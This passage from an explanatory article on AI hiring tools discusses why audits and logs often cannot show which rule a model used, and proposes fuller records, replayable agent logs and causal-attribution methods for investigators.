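Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still omit the rule the model learned. The closest requirement in the law is that the notice to candidates must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. "Test score and career history" would probably satisfy that requirement, as with the AI Act's technical documentation.

Records also often don't identify the model they describe. Gerchick and colleagues had audits from 2023 and 2024 for 13 reports, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a different ratio meant a different tool. Similarly, a saved explanation, such as a SHAP chart that shows career gaps as the main factor, is of little use if nobody knows whether it belongs to version 2 or version 3.

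Replaying a decision can be harder with a language model than with a small model. A small model gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, so an investigator needs only the model file, the applicant's details and the code that prepared them. A language model may give different answers to the same inputs even when its operator has turned off deliberate randomness. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The calculations depended slightly on how busy the server was, and all 1,000 replies matched once the engineers removed that dependence. A log that contains only the prompt and the model's name is therefore not enough to reproduce the model's response to an applicant's résumé.

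Vendors may hold information that neither the employer nor its auditor can see. Most employers in New York lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that they usually have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. The city's law applies only to employers, because the city cannot regulate developers based elsewhere.

Language models can add another company to the chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They consider a recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read résumés, score candidates and draw up a shortlist. Under the EU's AI Act, the recruitment system's provider is responsible for compliance, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the language model's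 developer. In that case, the employer knows even less than the provider, and the applicant knows less than the employer.

Some records disappear before anyone can use them. New York's audit summaries have to stay online for only six months after the employer last uses the tool, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Employers and auditors often posted each year's audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the older audit. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The AI Act will also allow providers to delete logs after six months.

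Finally, outsiders seldom learn what an organisation did about a fault. New York's law gives no guidance on repairing a tool with a low impact ratio, and the comptroller found that the department had not followed up to make sure companies fixed problems. An employer might respond to a ratio of 0.67 by replacing its model, lowering a threshold or doing nothing, and the next year's audit could look much the same in each case.

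### An inert step that looks decisive

These gaps are wider for AI agents, because any of several steps may have decided the outcome. Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (September 2026 draft) specifies what a provider would have to record so that investigators could later find out which step was responsible. In its four-step simulation, two methods attributed the outcome to different steps, which shows how easily investigators could blame a step that did nothing.

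The four steps form a chain, and each produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 are inert, meaning that they have no effect on the outcome. Step 2 retrieves some information, and is equally likely to return 0 or 1. Step 4 acts on the retrieval, copying its value 90% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

*y* = 0.5·*a*₂ + 0.5·*a*₄

where *a*₂ is the value from the retrieval and *a*₄ the value from the action. In the run under investigation both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

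Investigators can measure a step's effect by rerunning the process from that step many times and subtracting the original outcome from the average new one, but this method can give an inert step the same effect as a later step that changes the outcome. If they rerun the process from the retrieval, the outcome averages 0.5, so the retrieval's effect is −0.50. Rerunning from step 1, which is inert, also reruns the retrieval, so the outcome again averages 0.5 and step 1 gets the same −0.50. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every possible run of this chain, so more reruns wouldn't help.

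The remedy is to use new randomness only for the step under test and have every later step reuse its random draw from the original run. Repeating step 1 then changes nothing, because the retrieval returns the same result as before.

| Step | Affects the outcome? | Measured effect, new draws for later steps | Measured effect, original draws for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | No | −0.50 | 0 |
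| 2. Retrieval | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Inert | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Action | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When investigators reuse the original draws, an inert step always gets exactly 0, but so can a step that affects the outcome. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the retrieval. If investigators reuse the draw from such a run, the retrieval and the action always take opposite values, one 0 and the other 1. The outcome then stays at 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, because the retrieval's effect through the action cancels its direct effect. Investigators can detect the direct effect by holding the action at its original value and repeating only the retrieval, which shifts the average outcome by 0.25.

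A step that always gives the same answer to the same input also gets 0, however decisive it is. Rule B, for example, would reject the applicant with a career gap every time it was repeated. Mahale treats such a zero as a missing measurement. For a model like Rule B, investigators have to change the input.

### What the specification would add

Mahale sets out twelve requirements and groups them into levels. The lowest is what the AI Act will make providers file.

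| Level | What investigators can do | What the provider must record in addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read a general description and whatever events the provider chose to log | Nothing |
| 1 | Put the steps of one decision in order | Order and type of each step; its inputs and outputs; the fixed rule that turns the steps into a decision |
| 2 | Repeat one step while holding the rest constant | Keys to the random draws; the probabilities the model chose from; exact software and hardware; which tools are safe to run again; outside data as each tool read them |
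| 3 | Defend their conclusion against a sceptic | Logs kept as long as the documentation; who holds each part of the record; the direction of each effect, and how often a measure was undefined |

The keys at level 2 prevent confusion between the inert step and the retrieval. A key is a value from which software can regenerate a random draw. It must depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If it depends on the order of the software's calls, a rerun may use different draws without anyone noticing, and the inert step will look decisive again. Engineers can include keys with no extra effort when they design a system, but nobody can add them to old decisions.

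Most of the other items change a log's content more than its size, but the probabilities take up much more storage. If a language model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities and the log uses two bytes for each probability, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 200 megabytes. Mahale expects providers to resist this requirement. Without the probabilities, investigators could still estimate effects, but less precisely.

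No provider has tried the specification, and its cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the records that monitoring tools keep today identify the steps that matter, but he had no live system to run it on. His four-step chain shows that a common method can fail, but not how often it does in practice. A single scoring model such as Rule B needs far less than this, because it has only one step and no randomness.

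### Standards for logs

Technical standards could make some of these items ordinary practice. European standards bodies have drafted prEN 18229-1, on logging by AI systems, and collected comments on it until 20 August 2026. Drafts at that stage aren't public, so providers can't yet plan around it. The European Commission's request for the standard requires only that it cover everything in the AI Act's article on logging. That article sets no minimum log contents for hiring or credit systems, so, as Mahale remarks, each text relies on the other to specify what the logs must contain.

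An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Following it would not necessarily help a provider prove compliance in Europe, because the AI Act presumes that providers comply if they follow a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Mahale found no such standard for the Act as of September 2026.

### A record for the rejected applicant

The table below shows what a fuller record might contain for the applicant who scored 82 and has a two-year career gap. "Established" means that laws, audit manuals or logging tools already provide for the field, though many organisations leave it empty. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists tamper-evident logs of a system's actions and decisions among the recognised controls. "Proposed" marks fields that go beyond this practice.

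| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, with the fingerprint of the model file | Established |
| Inputs | Test score 82; career gap: yes | Established |
| Score | 0 (reject) | Established |
| Human decision | A recruiter confirmed the rejection on 14 January | Established |
| Claimed rule | Version 3 invites everyone without a career gap and rejects everyone with one. It ignores the test score. | Proposed |
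| Method and settings | Ran version 3 on every whole score from 0 to 100, with and without a gap: 202 cases | Proposed |
| Tests that could have refuted the claim | Score 100 with a gap: rejected. Score 0 without a gap: invited. The opposite result in either case would have refuted it. | Proposed |
| Known disagreement | Shapley values give the test score 0 with independent draws and +0.15 with conditional draws. Two of four equally accurate rules would have invited this applicant. | Proposed |
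| Reviewer | Head of recruitment, who did not build the model | Established for approving a model, proposed for reviewing its rule |
| Action | Applicant invited on 2 February. Version 4, which uses only the test score, replaced version 3. The employer is reviewing other high scorers with gaps. | Proposed |

The tests matter as much as the claim. The case with a score of 100 shows that the model doesn't follow the rule with the 85 threshold, and the case with a score of 0 and no gap shows that it doesn't require both a high score and no gap. Anyone who doubts the claim can repeat the tests on the saved model file in seconds.

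The field for method and settings makes it harder to pick a convenient explanation, which is a danger because analysts using the same software can reach conflicting conclusions about the same model. Ideally, the employer would choose the tests before seeing any results and record every result, including any that contradicted the claim.

Nobody can test every combination of hundreds of inputs, so the claim has to be narrower. An employer might write that it took a random sample of 2,000 past applications and removed the career gap from those that had one, then report how many rejections became invitations and how many decisions changed the other way. This wouldn't state the whole rule, and it could miss a proxy nobody thought to test. But it would give a reviewer much more information than an impact ratio does, and an outsider with access to the model could check it.

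The claimed rule, the method and the tests are the same for every applicant version 3 assessed, so the employer can store them once and link each applicant's entry to them. Each new applicant then adds only a line or two to the record.

### What such records would cost

A small model's audit trail needs little storage. Even if each entry takes 5 kilobytes, 1,000 applicants need only 5 megabytes. The investigation that produces the claimed rule costs more, because someone has to choose the tests and interpret the results. A large bank could afford this, but a small employer would probably have to get the analysis from its vendor.

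Privacy is a harder problem, because a career gap can reveal an illness or the birth of a child, and a rejected applicant may not want an employer to keep that fact for long. Mahale wants logs kept for as long as the technical documentation, which is ten years under the AI Act, but he hasn't analysed whether EU data protection law would allow it.

The employer can resolve part of the conflict by storing the two parts of the record separately. The claimed rule and its tests describe the model and contain no applicant's data, so the employer can keep them for ten years. It can keep the applicant's details in a separate file and delete them sooner. The permanent log holds only a fingerprint of those details, so deleting them leaves the chain of entries intact.

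However, an ordinary fingerprint wouldn't protect the applicant. There are only 202 possible combinations of score and gap, so anyone could compute all 202 fingerprints and find the match. The employer can prevent this by using a cryptographic commitment instead and deleting its secret key along with the details. The employer then can't replay the case unless the applicant has kept a copy.

Vendors will object that a written rule gives away their product. That is true of Rule B, because one sentence describes the whole model, but knowing how career gaps affect a model with hundreds of inputs wouldn't let a competitor rebuild it. The employer could also restrict the full record to regulators and courts, and give the applicant only the reason in her own case. Before buying a tool, the employer could insist on a contract that lets it run test cases and publish the results, which would provide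 much of the benefit without access to the vendor's code.

Applicants might use a published rule to game the model. Someone who knew that version 3 rejects applicants with employment gaps could hide one by stretching the dates of an earlier job, which would put honest applicants at a disadvantage. If the model used the test score instead, people would practise for the test, which might or might not make them better at the work. The danger is therefore greatest when a model relies on something that is easy to fake and has little to do with the job. An employer using such a model has reason to change the rule as well as to hide it. Releasing the rule after a hiring round ends would protect only that round, because the next round's applicants could read it.

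Retraining makes a record out of date, but the fingerprint of the model file shows that this has happened. The employer can then rerun the same tests on the new version automatically. For version 4 of the hiring model, the 202 cases would reveal any change in the rule. For a larger model, any changed answer proves that the rule has changed, but the tests could miss some changes. For a tabular foundation model, the record also needs a fingerprint of the past cases the employer supplied.

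The most serious obstacle may be legal risk. If an employer records that its model rejects everyone with a career gap, it has created evidence for anyone who sues it. *Null Compliance* describes the same incentive in New York, where ignoring the audit law could cost an employer at most $547,500 a year (assuming one violation a day at the maximum fine of $1,500), while a discrimination case can cost far more. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish an honest audit. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by giving some protection to employers that find, record and promptly repair a fault, or by fining those that never looked. The protection would have to be limited, or employers could safely keep using a bad rule once they had recorded it.
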